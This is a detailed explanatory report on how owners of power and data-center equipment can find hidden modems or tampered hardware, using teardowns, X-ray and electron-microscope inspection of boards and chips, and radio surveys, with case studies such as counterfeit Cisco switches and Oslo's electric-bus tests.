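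If the module has no power and no SIM, and the parts that would link it to the processor are missing from the board, it is almost certainly an unused factory option, and the owner only needs to record it. If it has power, an active subscription and a route to the control processor, it is a working communication channel, even if the manufacturer uses it only for warranty service. In that case the owner should preserve the unit as evidence, stop installing the model and isolate the drives already in use.

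Many real cases would probably fall between the two, such as a working modem that can send measurements but cannot receive commands. None of these tests establishes intent, but they produce results that others can check. The public still lacks such results for the two inverters in which the Energy Department's laboratories found communications that did not match the documents.

### Two counterfeit network switches

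The best published example of the whole procedure concerns network equipment. In fall 2019, some of an IT company's Cisco switches stopped working after a software upgrade and turned out to be counterfeit. The company asked F-Secure, a Finnish security firm, whether the counterfeits also contained a back door. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes how F-Secure's hardware team compared two of them with a genuine switch from an authorized distributor.

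On the outside, the counterfeits differed only slightly from the genuine switch. One had brighter white port numbers and misaligned text, which few people would notice without a genuine switch beside it. Inside, both counterfeits lacked a holographic sticker. Their main memory chips also came from a different maker, but that may only be because the genuine switch was a later hardware version. One counterfeit had soldering residue around its memory chip, a sign that someone had replaced the chip.

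That switch, Counterfeit A, had an extra circuit board on the underside of its processor board. Wires connected the extra board to a small memory chip, and a blob of resin covered a component with its markings erased. The makers of Counterfeit B had instead redesigned the processor board itself and replaced the small memory chip with an unknown one, its markings removed with a laser. Counting the boards would have exposed A but not B. The redesign suggested that the counterfeiters had ample resources and had either obtained Cisco's design files or put great effort into reproducing them.

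The firmware results show that an examination can miss tampering if it stops early. The team copied the main software from Counterfeit A while it was running, and its hash matched that of the official version. The team found changes in the code that starts the switch only after removing the memory chips and reading them directly. These changes altered the main software after it had loaded, so the stored copy stayed unchanged. The team then recorded the signals around the extra board and found that it changed part of a security program as the processor loaded it, which defeated the switch's checks for unauthorized software.

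All the changes that the team could read were meant to get past Cisco's authenticity and licensing checks. Janushkevich concluded "with a reasonable level of confidence" that nobody had added a back door. The team could not rule one out completely because the data from Counterfeit B's unknown chip appeared to be encrypted, and they could not analyze it further. Janushkevich told Channel Futures, in *Counterfeit Cisco Switches Investigation Finds Security Posture Weakened*, that the counterfeiters probably just wanted money, but that attackers use similar methods to plant back doors.

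The study shows that a teardown can prove that someone altered hardware and explain most of what the alteration does. But the team had a genuine switch, official software to compare with and a good reason for suspicion. An owner inspecting a new battery inverter from an uncooperative manufacturer might have none of these.

### The Energy Department's program

The US program closest to routine teardowns of power equipment is Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems, or CyTRICS, which the Energy Department runs at six national laboratories. According to the Department of Energy's *Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS)*, it began in 2018 and reached initial operation in 2021 after a year of pilot tests. Staff choose products by scoring how much damage a failure could do and how widely the industry uses them, with extra weight for national security.

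Manufacturers sign an agreement and usually supply the equipment, documents and help with configuration. The laboratories follow a standard process so that results from different sites are comparable. They list the hardware and software components, test for weaknesses and report the results to the manufacturer. The lists go into a shared database, so if a flaw turns up in one chip or software library, analysts can look for other products that contain it.

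The published results are mostly security flaws. Kleinheider mentions flaws found in GE protective relays during the 2018 trial, and three in Hitachi Energy products, including an insecure startup process. Idaho National Laboratory lists a GE advisory covering a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and an examination of Hitachi's RED670, a relay that protects power lines. These findings are useful because such relays can disconnect a whole site, but none is a hidden radio or an altered chip.

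This may partly reflect which products the program receives. The Department of Energy's *CESER Strengthens Energy Sector Cybersecurity Through Expanded GE Vernova Collaboration* (2025) reports six participating organizations. The program's website, Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS)*, names Hitachi Energy, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories as industry partners. None of these is Chinese. A manufacturer with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer, and one that does volunteer can choose which unit to send. The laboratories can also buy equipment themselves, which is a better way to test for rogue components.

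No public count of the products examined seems to exist. The Department of Energy says in its *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification* that it wants to test 10% more systems each year and include more equipment from the oil, gas and nuclear industries. Without a starting number, outsiders can't tell how many more products that means. The program is clearly still active, but a data center owner can't look up whether it has examined a particular drive or UPS, because Idaho National Laboratory keeps its security assessments confidential and gives reports only to the manufacturer or the sponsor.

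### What it costs and what it misses

Neither Janushkevich nor the Energy Department gives a cost per unit. F-Secure published its report in July 2020, less than a year after the switches failed, but much of that time may have gone into writing or waiting. The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) requested $20 million for CyTRICS and the wider supply-chain program, down from $29 million the year before. The cost per teardown can't be calculated from that figure, because the money also pays for standards and new tools and the number of products isn't public.

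As a rough estimate, two people might need two days to open a drive, photograph it and identify the main parts, which would cost about $8,000 at an assumed $250 an hour each. Tracing the circuits and analyzing the firmware could easily take one specialist another four weeks, adding $40,000. Trying to read an encrypted chip could cost far more and still not give an answer. The owner also loses the unit, which is a minor cost for a small pump drive but a serious one for a large UPS.

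Opening a sealed compartment may also void the unit's warranty, and removing chips can invalidate its safety certification. Before signing the purchase contract, an owner would be wise to negotiate the right to open a few units, while the supplier still wants the sale. Units should not return to service after a full teardown.

Some components are hard to find even in an open unit, including radios built into the main processor. Sealed modules are another common obstacle because manufacturers fill them with resin to keep out moisture, and cutting through the resin can destroy the circuit. Re-marked chips are even harder to detect. A blank chip, like those in the counterfeit switches, at least looks suspicious, but a convincing false marking leads the inspector to the wrong data sheet. To check the marking, the inspector has to test the chip electrically or look inside the package.

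Even a perfect teardown covers only the unit examined. A clean result cannot rule out a targeted alteration in another unit, and it is weak evidence about next year's deliveries of the same model, which may have a different communication board.

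## What can X-rays and microscopes show about boards and chips?

A teardown can miss things hidden from view, such as a copper track inside a circuit board or a module sealed in resin. X-rays can reveal both without cutting anything. Microscopes can show the individual transistors inside a chip, but reaching them usually destroys the chip.

### Flat images, tomography and laminography

An ordinary X-ray image records how much of a beam passes through an object to a detector on the other side. Copper and solder absorb more than plastic or fiberglass, so tracks and chips stand out against the board. One image takes seconds and can reveal a chip inside a blob of resin, or the wires inside a chip's package. *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, also describes research on using X-rays to find components hidden between a board's layers (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024).

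In a flat X-ray image, everything in the beam's path overlaps. A control board may have six copper layers, and tracks on different layers seem to cross even though they never touch. Computed tomography (CT) avoids this by taking hundreds or thousands of images while the object turns. Software then calculates how strongly each point in the object absorbs X-rays, so the inspector can look at one copper layer at a time and follow a track from an unlisted modem to the control processor.

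CT suits compact objects better than flat ones. When a board is edge-on to the beam, the X-rays have to cross its whole width, and few get through. Laminography tilts the axis of rotation so that the beam always crosses the board at a slant. *Laminography as a tool for imaging large-size samples with high resolution* (Nikitin, Wildenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a version built for slabs of mouse brain, but other groups use the same geometry for chips.

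Scanning over a limited range of angles makes the image blurrier in the depth direction, because the detector never records a side view. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, scanned a chip this way at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They calculated that depth resolution would be 1.6 times worse than sideways resolution, and 3.5 times worse if they did not rotate the chip at all. On a circuit board, this blur can make tracks on neighboring layers look connected.

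### Large objects and thick metal

A detector has a fixed number of pixels, so a wider view shows less detail. If 2,000 pixels span a board 200 millimeters wide, each covers 0.1 millimeters. That is fine enough to find a modem but too coarse to show the wires inside a chip package, which are often about 0.025 millimeters thick.

To see more detail, the operator moves the object closer to the X-ray source, which enlarges its shadow. The magnification is the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to object. A board 300 millimeters wide must stay at least 150 millimeters from the source to rotate freely. By contrast, Fonseca and colleagues reached a magnification of about 25,000 by generating the X-rays just 10 micrometers from the circuit. They first had to thin the chip to about 12 micrometers, much thinner than a sheet of paper.

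An operator can also scan a large board in sections and join the images. But halving the size of the smallest visible detail requires eight times as many points in the three-dimensional image, so scan times grow quickly.

Thick metal also makes power equipment hard to X-ray. At 100 kiloelectronvolts, about two-thirds of X-rays pass through a millimeter of copper, but less than 2% pass through a centimeter. A transformer with an iron core and several centimeters of copper winding is practically opaque. Higher-energy X-rays penetrate further, but Nikitin and colleagues point out that they also reduce resolution and make it harder to tell materials apart.

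Aluminum heat sinks are more transparent, but their fins put stripes across the image, and the power transistors attached to them often sit on copper plates. In CT, dense metal also causes streaks because it absorbs the lower-energy X-rays first, which changes the beam in a way that simple reconstruction software doesn't account for. These streaks can hide a small chip next to a copper bar.

X-raying a closed drive cabinet is unlikely to show much of its control board. Cargo scanners could penetrate the cabinet, but at best they show details millimeters across. Taking the boards off their heat sinks first works better, but it gives up much of the advantage of inspecting equipment without opening it. Communication parts are mostly on control boards, which are easier to X-ray because they are thin and contain little heavy metal. Copying the firmware before a long scan is sensible, because a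 high X-ray dose can corrupt some memory chips.

### Comparing a board with its reference

Software can look for unexpected parts by lining up an image of the board with an image of a reference unit or with the design file, then marking the differences. The simplest method subtracts the brightness of one image from the other, pixel by pixel. An extra chip shows up as a patch and a missing track as a line, but shadows and slight shifts of the board under the camera also show up as differences.

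In *RefDiffNet*, Edula, Badwe and Bagade (2026) measured how much a reference image helps detect defects on boards. Their program evens out the lighting, separates extra material from missing material, and highlights both for an ordinary defect detector. They scored the detectors with F1, a measure that falls when a detector misses defects or raises false alarms. On a public collection of board photographs, the reference image raised one small detector's score from 95.3% to 98.3% and another's from 94.4% to 97.8%. A third improved by only 0.3 points.

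These results are good, but they concern manufacturing faults in bare copper, such as broken or stray tracks. An added modem is much larger than a stray track and should be easier to find, but a deliberately concealed change could be much harder.

Software can also look for missing parts. *PCB-MC* (2026) introduces 615 board images with more than 9,400 missing components marked. The software has to infer each missing part from its exposed solder pads and printed outline. A facility owner could use such software to list the empty positions where a factory could fit a radio, then check whether they are also empty on the next delivery.

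*TREX-F* (2025) also describes software that builds a template of a circuit board from X-ray CT slices and checks other boards against it to judge whether they are authentic. Its average accuracy was at least 95% on three small boards popular with hobbyists and developers. At a 5% error rate, an owner checking 200 boards would get about ten wrong answers. The test boards also had none of the heavy metal found in a drive or UPS.

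Changes to a board can be hidden from both photographs and X-rays. *Stealth Attacks on PCBs* (2024) reports experiments with altered boards and concludes that such changes are "extremely hard to detect if done thoroughly". The altered boards did not work, so the experiments show that a part can be hidden, but not that the hidden part could do anything useful. A change may also leave nothing to see. According to *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (2026), someone could alter a track's cross-section so that the track ages faster, while changing its resistance too little for inspection to detect.

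Harrison and colleagues are skeptical of this field. They found few studies that measured how well a method detects realistic tampering, and most research groups had used their own test cases, which makes the results hard to compare. They would rather start with encryption and signed firmware, which work however well an attacker hides a part. This is good advice for the digital side of a controller. But they acknowledge that encryption cannot protect analog signals or simple switches, and power equipment depends on both. An inverter's control board, for example, has to accept the voltage it receives from a current sensor, so inspection is still useful there.

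### Opening the package

A board image shows each chip only as a black rectangle with a part number. To check the number, a laboratory can dissolve the plastic package with acid and look at the silicon under an optical microscope. Manufacturers often put their logo and a design number on the silicon, so this can expose a re-marked chip. But an optical microscope cannot resolve the transistors of a modern chip, because they are smaller than the wavelength of visible light.

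A scanning electron microscope moves a narrow beam of electrons over a chip's surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. Since it mainly shows the surface, analysts have to destroy the chip to see inside it, either by removing its layers one at a time or by grinding away the silicon from behind to reach the transistors.

X-ray ptychography can image a chip without slicing it. A very uniform X-ray beam moves across the chip in small overlapping steps, and a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step. Software reconstructs an image from these patterns, and repeating the process from many angles produces a three-dimensional image. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland achieved a record resolution of 4 nanometers. Collecting the data took 40 hours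 at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. An upgraded synchrotron could in theory collect it in an hour.

An earlier version combined ptychography with laminography and reached a resolution of 18.9 nanometers. It needed a few thousand viewing angles, according to *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023), which describes software that needs only a sixteenth as many. Even so, a year after its record, the Swiss team wrote that X-ray methods at this resolution were too slow for large-scale chip inspection (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, 2025).

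Laboratory X-ray machines don't need a synchrotron, but they cover very little area. Fonseca and colleagues resolved details of 75 to 80 nanometers, while commercial machines resolve 300 nanometers at best. They spent about 10 hours on a region a few hundredths of a millimeter across. At that speed, one square millimeter would take more than three years. They think two hours per region would have been enough, but a square millimeter would still take most of a year. An electron microscope can photograph a square millimeter in a day or two, so it remains the practical choice for searching a whole chip.

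### Forty planted changes

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the best test of such a search. The test used four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers). Controllers in power equipment often use chips from similar generations because they don't need the newest ones.

The team could not alter finished chips, so it altered their layout files instead. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that Moos had designed the chips and still had these files. A "red team" made ten changes at random positions in each file, so that it no longer matched the genuine chip. A "blue team" then had to find the mismatches without knowing where they were.

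The changes involved standard cells, the small ready-made blocks of logic from which designers assemble a digital chip. Each chip had a working cell in four places where the altered drawing showed only filler, and a different cell from the one drawn in six others. Only 40 of the about 3.4 million cells on the four chips did not match the drawings.

The blue team milled and etched each chip from the back, took several thousand images and stitched them together. It then lined up the combined image with the drawing, cropped out each cell and compared it with a typical cell of the same type. Imaging took 23 to 53 hours per chip, and the comparison took another two to five.

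The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell. The three it missed were replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, many of them due to dirt. On the smallest chip, a speck of dust or a hair could cover a whole row of cells. That number is tolerable, since an analyst could look through that many small images in a day.

It wasn't clear whether better images would have caught the last three. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalyzed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026). They compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots in each cell. To reduce the effect of dirt and noise, they built a typical pattern for each cell type from 50 examples. This method found all the replaced cells on all four chips.

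| Chip generation | Cells | Added cells found, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False alarms for replaced cells, 2023 | False alarms for replaced cells, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
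| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

The method raised too many false alarms on the 65-nanometer chip because it mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. The older method worked better on those images, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both. The computing ran on a laptop, and manual checks took two to four hours per chip.

They also found that some cells with different functions look alike. The red team had chosen its replacements at random, but a skilled attacker would choose these lookalikes. In the 28-nanometer design, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical via patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometer designs had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometer design had a pair that was nearly identical. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0. A sharper image of the same kind would not distinguish the cells in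 the identical pairs. Dorschel and colleagues showed on paper, without making a chip, that a few such swaps could disable a processor's access controls.

Chip designers can solve much of this by not using the lookalike cells. In a test on the 28-nanometer design, leaving them out increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. But the buyer of a finished drive can't choose which cells its chips contain and has no easy way to find out.

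### Can changes to doping escape inspection?

Doping means adding traces of other elements to silicon, which determines whether a region carries current mainly as negative or positive charge. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that someone could sabotage a circuit by changing only the doping of its existing transistors, leaving all the wiring unchanged. They applied the idea to the design of a random number generator in Intel processors, which matters because predictable random numbers can make encryption keys guessable.

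Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* quotes the researchers as describing their alterations as "resistant to most detection techniques, including fine-grain optical inspection". They also thought that comparison with a reference chip would fail. The headline's "undetectable" is stronger than their claim, but they did assume in the paper that doping would be invisible in images.

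Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues disproved that assumption in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014). They took a chip that relied on the same principle and removed its layers down to the contacts, where the wiring meets the transistors. Under an electron microscope, differently doped regions charge differently and so look brighter or darker, which let the team distinguish all four combinations of doping. A focused ion beam, which scans the surface with charged atoms instead of electrons, gave a partial result that was still good enough.

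The reply shows that doping can be imaged, but the 2013 paper is still right that an ordinary inspection will miss the change if the analyst photographs only the wiring. Imaging the contact layer can take up to 16 times as many pictures as imaging a metal layer, according to Sugawara and colleagues. If the same factor applied to the 36 hours that the blue team spent on its 28-nanometer chip, imaging would take 24 days. Dorschel and colleagues expect that it would be costly and difficult to get uniformly good images of doping across a whole chip. They suggest this method as an extra step where the stakes justify it.

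### Finding a reference worth trusting

A data center owner may find it harder to get a trustworthy reference than a good image. Becker's (2013) conference slides include a diagram of chip testing with the words "How to get it?" beside the reference chip. Harrison and colleagues think physical inspection of boards usually needs a reference, because data sheets rarely describe a part's texture, markings or exact dimensions closely enough to judge the part without one.

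An inspector can compare a board with the manufacturer's design files or with a second unit. The design files can expose a part that someone added after the design was finished, but not one that the manufacturer itself included. The second unit should preferably have a different distributor and production date, but comparing the two won't reveal an alteration made to every unit of the model. When neither reference is good enough, an engineer has to work out what each part is for.

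The original layout is harder to get for a chip than for a board. The layout file belongs to the company that designed the chip, which guards it closely, and a drive manufacturer that buys finished chips would not normally have a copy. Puschner and colleagues had theirs only because one of them was the designer. They also assumed that the original layout was free of back doors. If a designer had included one, the chip would still match the layout, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

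The 2026 method reduces this dependence because it learns what each type of cell looks like from the suspect chip itself, but it still needs the layout to determine which cell belongs where. Without a layout, a laboratory can compare the chip with one of the same part number from an authorized distributor. This is a reasonable test for counterfeits, but not for changes the factory made to every chip.

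The table gives rough values for each method. The board figures are estimates for a bare control board about 200 millimeters wide, and the chip times leave out preparation.

| Method | Smallest visible change | Time per item | Does the item survive? | Is a reference needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with automated comparison | About 0.1 mm, on the surface only | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Usually |
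| Flat X-ray | About 0.1 mm, with layers overlapping | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Helpful; an obvious extra part may stand out without one |
| CT or laminography of a board | About 0.1 mm for the whole board; finer for a small region | An hour to a day | Yes, apart from possible memory errors | Helpful for tracing connections; needed for automated comparison |
| Opened package under an optical microscope | Maker's marks and large circuit blocks | Hours | Usually not | A known genuine chip |
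| Laboratory X-ray tomography of a chip | 75–80 nm | About 10 hours for a tiny region | No, in the 2026 experiment | Yes, to find a subtle change |
| Electron microscopy of logic cells | One replaced cell, unless it has a lookalike | 23–53 hours of imaging | No | Yes, the original layout |
| Electron microscopy of doping | The doping type of a transistor | Up to 16 times as many images as for a metal layer | No | Yes |
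| X-ray ptychography | 4 nm | 40 hours for a small volume | The silicon can, in principle | Yes, to find a subtle change |

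## Can a radio survey find a hidden modem?

A surveyor can look for a hidden modem by searching for transmissions or other radio emissions, either around one unit or across a building. The equipment can keep running in a closed cabinet during the survey, because a working modem has to transmit and some of its signal escapes. X-raying a control board, by contrast, usually requires stopping the machine and taking the board out. The main weakness of a radio survey is that a modem gives off almost nothing to detect when it isn't transmitting.

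### The instruments

The basic instrument is a spectrum analyzer, a receiver that plots signal strength across a range of frequencies. A surveyor uses it to sweep an equipment room for peaks that don't belong to a known transmitter, then uses a directional antenna to find where a signal is strongest. In many cellular bands, phones and modems transmit on different frequencies from cell towers, which helps the surveyor distinguish their signals from the towers'. Many analyzers step through the range, so they can miss a short burst at one frequency while measuring another. Wi-Fi is easier to find because an active access point normally transmits a beacon signal about ten times a second.

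A near-field probe is a small wire loop that an engineer holds within a few centimeters of a circuit board. It picks up little from sources farther away, so it can show which chip or cable is emitting. The cabinet has to be open and the unit running, so this test also needs an electrician.

As in the pump-drive example, engineers can also try to make a modem transmit by putting the unit in a shielded chamber with a test base station that imitates a mobile operator's mast. A powered modem scans for networks and sends a registration request when it finds one it is set up to accept. The SIM can usually detect the imitation, so the connection fails, but the request has already revealed the modem.

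Detecting no signal in the chamber is weaker evidence than detecting one, because the firmware may be keeping the modem switched off, or the modem may use only a network or frequency band that the test station isn't imitating. A large UPS will not fit in most chambers, and running the test station in an open equipment hall could disrupt public networks and would generally be illegal without a license.

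Another instrument, the nonlinear junction detector, can find electronics that are switched off. It transmits at one frequency and measures the signal returned at two and three times that frequency. Semiconductor junctions, the boundaries inside diodes and transistors, produce these multiples. The detector works well on a wooden table or a plaster wall, where there should be no electronics. Inside a motor drive, every chip and power transistor responds, so a hidden modem's response would not stand out. At a data center the detector is mainly useful for places like empty cable ducts, and even there corroded metal joints can cause false alarms.

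### The arithmetic at 800 MHz

Engineers measure radio power in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt. Each increase of 10 decibels multiplies the power by ten. A typical 4G modem transmits at up to 23 dBm, about 200 milliwatts.

A modem emits a weak radio signal even when it is only receiving. Its local oscillator, the circuit that tunes the receiver, generates a steady tone, and some of this leaks out through the antenna. The leakage varies between designs, but −80 dBm (a hundred-millionth of a milliwatt) is a reasonable assumption.

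A signal sent between simple antennas in free space loses 20 log₁₀(4πd/λ) decibels over a distance d, where λ is the wavelength. At 800 MHz the wavelength is 0.375 meters, so the loss is about 30 decibels at 1 meter and 70 at 100 meters.

The surveyor's receiver also has a noise floor, below which signals are hard to detect. Thermal noise at room temperature is −174 dBm for each hertz of bandwidth. A filter 10 kHz wide lets in 40 decibels more noise, and the receiver's own circuits might add another 6, which puts the floor at −128 dBm.

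| Source | Power sent | At 1 m | At 10 m | At 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modem transmitting at full power | 23 dBm | −7 dBm | −27 dBm | −47 dBm |
| Silent receiver, assumed leakage | −80 dBm | −110 dBm | −130 dBm | −150 dBm |

The modem is easy to detect at 100 meters while it is transmitting. The 10 kHz filter passes only part of a 4G signal, which usually occupies at least 180 kHz, but that part still arrives at about −60 dBm, nearly 70 decibels above the noise.

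The silent receiver's leak is 18 decibels above the noise floor at 1 meter, drops below it at a little under 8 meters, and is 22 decibels below it at 100 meters. Because the leak is nearly a pure tone, a 10 Hz filter would lower the noise floor to −158 dBm and, in theory, make the leak detectable at 100 meters. In a real building, however, the surveyor would then find many faint tones from computers and power supplies, with little to show which one came from a modem.

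### Walls and electrical noise

Detection is harder in a real equipment room. Suppose a steel cabinet and a concrete wall together weaken the signal by 40 decibels, and electrical noise raises the noise floor by 20 decibels, to −108 dBm. At 100 meters, the modem's signal in the 10 kHz filter falls to about −100 dBm, only 8 decibels above the noise. The surveyor could still detect it, but would do better to move closer. The signal leaking from the silent receiver would be undetectable outside the cabinet, and even 1 meter from an open cabinet it would be slightly weaker than the noise.

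Motor drives produce this noise because they switch hundreds of volts thousands of times a second. Most of it is at much lower frequencies, so 20 decibels is rather pessimistic for 800 MHz. However, nearby processors and network equipment also add noise.

A modem near a mast also reduces its power, often by 20 decibels or more, because it doesn't need full power to reach it. In a basement with poor reception, the modem transmits at or near full power, which partly offsets the signal lost in the walls.

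### Research on silent receivers

Researchers are studying how to detect silent receivers, mostly because of concern about eavesdroppers and hidden cameras. *On the Detection of Passive Eavesdroppers in the MIMO Wiretap Channel* (2013) explains that one standard technique requires synchronizing with the signal that leaks from the receiver's oscillator, which is "exceedingly difficult" because the leak is so weak. The paper proposes a method that uses several antennas instead, but it assumes that the searcher knows the oscillator's frequency or has a good estimate. In many modern receivers the oscillator runs at the frequency of the incoming signal, so the much stronger signal from the mast would probably mask a modem's leak.

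*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes a system called Ghostbuster that tries to get around this problem. It uses several antennas to separate the leak from ordinary transmissions, then cancels the stronger signals.

Processors and memory chips also leak radio signals from their internal clocks. *SpyDir* (2026) uses these signals to locate a hidden camera, while earlier systems could only detect that one was present. An unexplained clock signal is a useful clue in a hotel room, but much less useful in a drive, whose own processors and memory leak in the same way.

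*To See or Not to See* (2025), a survey of device identification, lists laptops, cameras, microphones and two-way radios among the devices that researchers have searched for. Results from those searches probably don't carry over well to a modem in a steel cabinet full of power electronics.

### One sweep or continuous monitoring

In practice, a radio survey tests whether something transmitted during the survey. A clean result does little to rule out a modem that was off, asleep or only receiving.

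Suppose a modem sends a ten-second report once a day, at a time the surveyor doesn't know. A two-hour sweep has about a 1 in 12 chance of catching it, and ten sweeps at random times have a 58% chance of catching at least one report. Even these figures assume the surveyor is within range and measuring the right frequency. A sensor that records continuously within range should catch the report within a day.

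Neither approach will detect a modem that stays dormant throughout the survey. The surveyor can try to wake it by restarting the unit or disconnecting its wired network during planned maintenance.

For continuous monitoring, an owner installs fixed receivers across the site and compares the signals they pick up to estimate where each transmitter is. Bastille advertises sensors that cover 25 MHz to 7.125 GHz and locate a transmitter to within one to three meters. The frequency range includes the main cellular bands, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. It leaves out the highest 5G bands and some satellite links, but these work badly from inside a steel cabinet. With an error of three meters, staff might still have to open several neighboring drives. The company also says it can pinpoint hidden modems "the moment they power on", which can only be true if the modem transmits at that moment.

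The sensors' clocks, oscillators and power supplies also emit radio noise. *Can Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Protect Passive Radio Sciences?* (2026) calls this the "monitoring paradox" because the noise can spoil the measurements of the radio telescopes that the monitoring is meant to protect. The noise hardly affects a search for a transmitting modem, but it would matter in a search for a silent one.

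Radio monitoring also doesn't normally show where encrypted data is going. In August 2026 it emerged that cameras on the Royal Navy's uncrewed K3 Scout boats had sent a "heartbeat", a short message that can show a device is working, to an internet address in China. A routine cybersecurity assessment found the message, according to Business Standard's *UK Navy finds Chinese parts in unmanned vessels, officials deny data breach* (2026). The Ministry of Defence said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed its data or systems. Uncrewed boats transmit all the time, so a radio survey alone would probably not have raised suspicion. If equipment uses the site's own network, an owner learns more by checking where its traffic goes.

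### Phones and authorized radios

Staff phones are the biggest source of false alarms. They use the same bands and protocols as a cellular modem. Encryption and temporary identifiers also make it hard for a sensor to tell the two apart. If a site has 300 staff phones and each transmits 20 times a day, the sensors record 6,000 transmissions a day. If the software mistakes 1% of these for transmissions from fixed equipment, staff have 60 false alarms a day to investigate.

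Movement is the best way to distinguish a hidden modem from a phone, because staff take their phones home at the end of a shift, while a modem in a pump drive stays where it is. A transmission from the same spot at 3 a.m. every night is worth checking in person, though it may come from a phone that someone left charging. Owners can also keep phones out of equipment rooms and do the first sweep before most of the staff move in. The survey will still pick up phones outside the fence and, on a large site, those of contractors and delivery drivers.

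Many radios in a data center are authorized, including handheld radios, wireless sensors and the service modems in generators. The owner needs a list of them, with their locations and normal behavior, and has to update it after every repair. Even with a good list, staff may attribute a hidden modem's transmissions to an authorized modem in the same cabinet.

### Shielding

An owner could try to stop a hidden modem from connecting rather than try to find it. Radio observatories already control emissions strictly, using shielding, filtered power supplies, careful grounding and optical fiber, which carries data without acting as an antenna.

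Blocking a modem takes a lot of shielding. A signal loses about 90 decibels over 1 kilometer of free space, and an ordinary 4G connection can tolerate a total loss of roughly 140 decibels, so a modem 1 kilometer from a mast might still connect from inside a room that blocks 40 decibels. Some low-power modems tolerate about 20 decibels more. Buildings and terrain usually add losses, so partial shielding may be enough in a basement, but the owner would have to test it.

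Every door, pipe and air vent can let signals through shielding, and cooling equipment needs many pipes and vents. Shielding is more realistic for a small control room than for chillers, transformers and generators, which often stand outdoors, where reception is best. It also blocks staff phones and emergency crews' radios, and US fire codes often require coverage for those radios. Private owners in the United States cannot legally jam the signals instead.

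### Two buses in a Norwegian mine

The best-known recent test that used radio isolation involved city buses. In summer 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses in a disused mine at Sandvika. One was a new model from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. The mine "blocks all radio communications", according to ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses*, so the testers could examine the buses without outside interference. Bus-News' *Norway Ruter examines cybersecurity risks in Chinese electric buses* reports that specialists from the telecom company Telenor and the University of South-Eastern Norway supported the work.

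The project, called Lion Cage, examined whether the buses' cameras could be used for surveillance and whether a manufacturer could affect a bus remotely. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, while the VDL bus could not. The Yutong bus also had a mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, that gave access to the control system for its battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The testers also found flaws in an update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

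Ruter first said that the cameras were not connected to the internet. In a June 2026 update, *How we work with preparedness and security*, it said that the cameras do send images over the internet, through a system added later, but only to the bus operators.

The finding about remote access is plausible, but Ruter did not report that anyone had stopped a bus remotely. The Danish transport company Movia said the results showed that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of a bus, according to Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). Movia's statement doesn't necessarily contradict Ruter's, because disabling a bus remotely is different from driving it. Ruter's public summary contains no radio measurements. Remote updating was an ordinary feature of the bus, so the test is better evidence about what a built-in modem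 can reach than about how to find a hidden one.

Yutong called remote control of the bus "technically impossible". Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's claim that the communication unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. Yutong also said that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. This is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the battery and power supply. A published wiring diagram or a supervised attempt to send a command would probably settle the matter.

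*Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*, an article in the German transport magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, criticized Ruter for not testing a modern European bus with similar connectivity. This is a fair objection to any claim that Chinese buses are uniquely risky, but it doesn't affect the finding about the Yutong bus. Ruter has since said that the problem is the technology, not where a bus was made.

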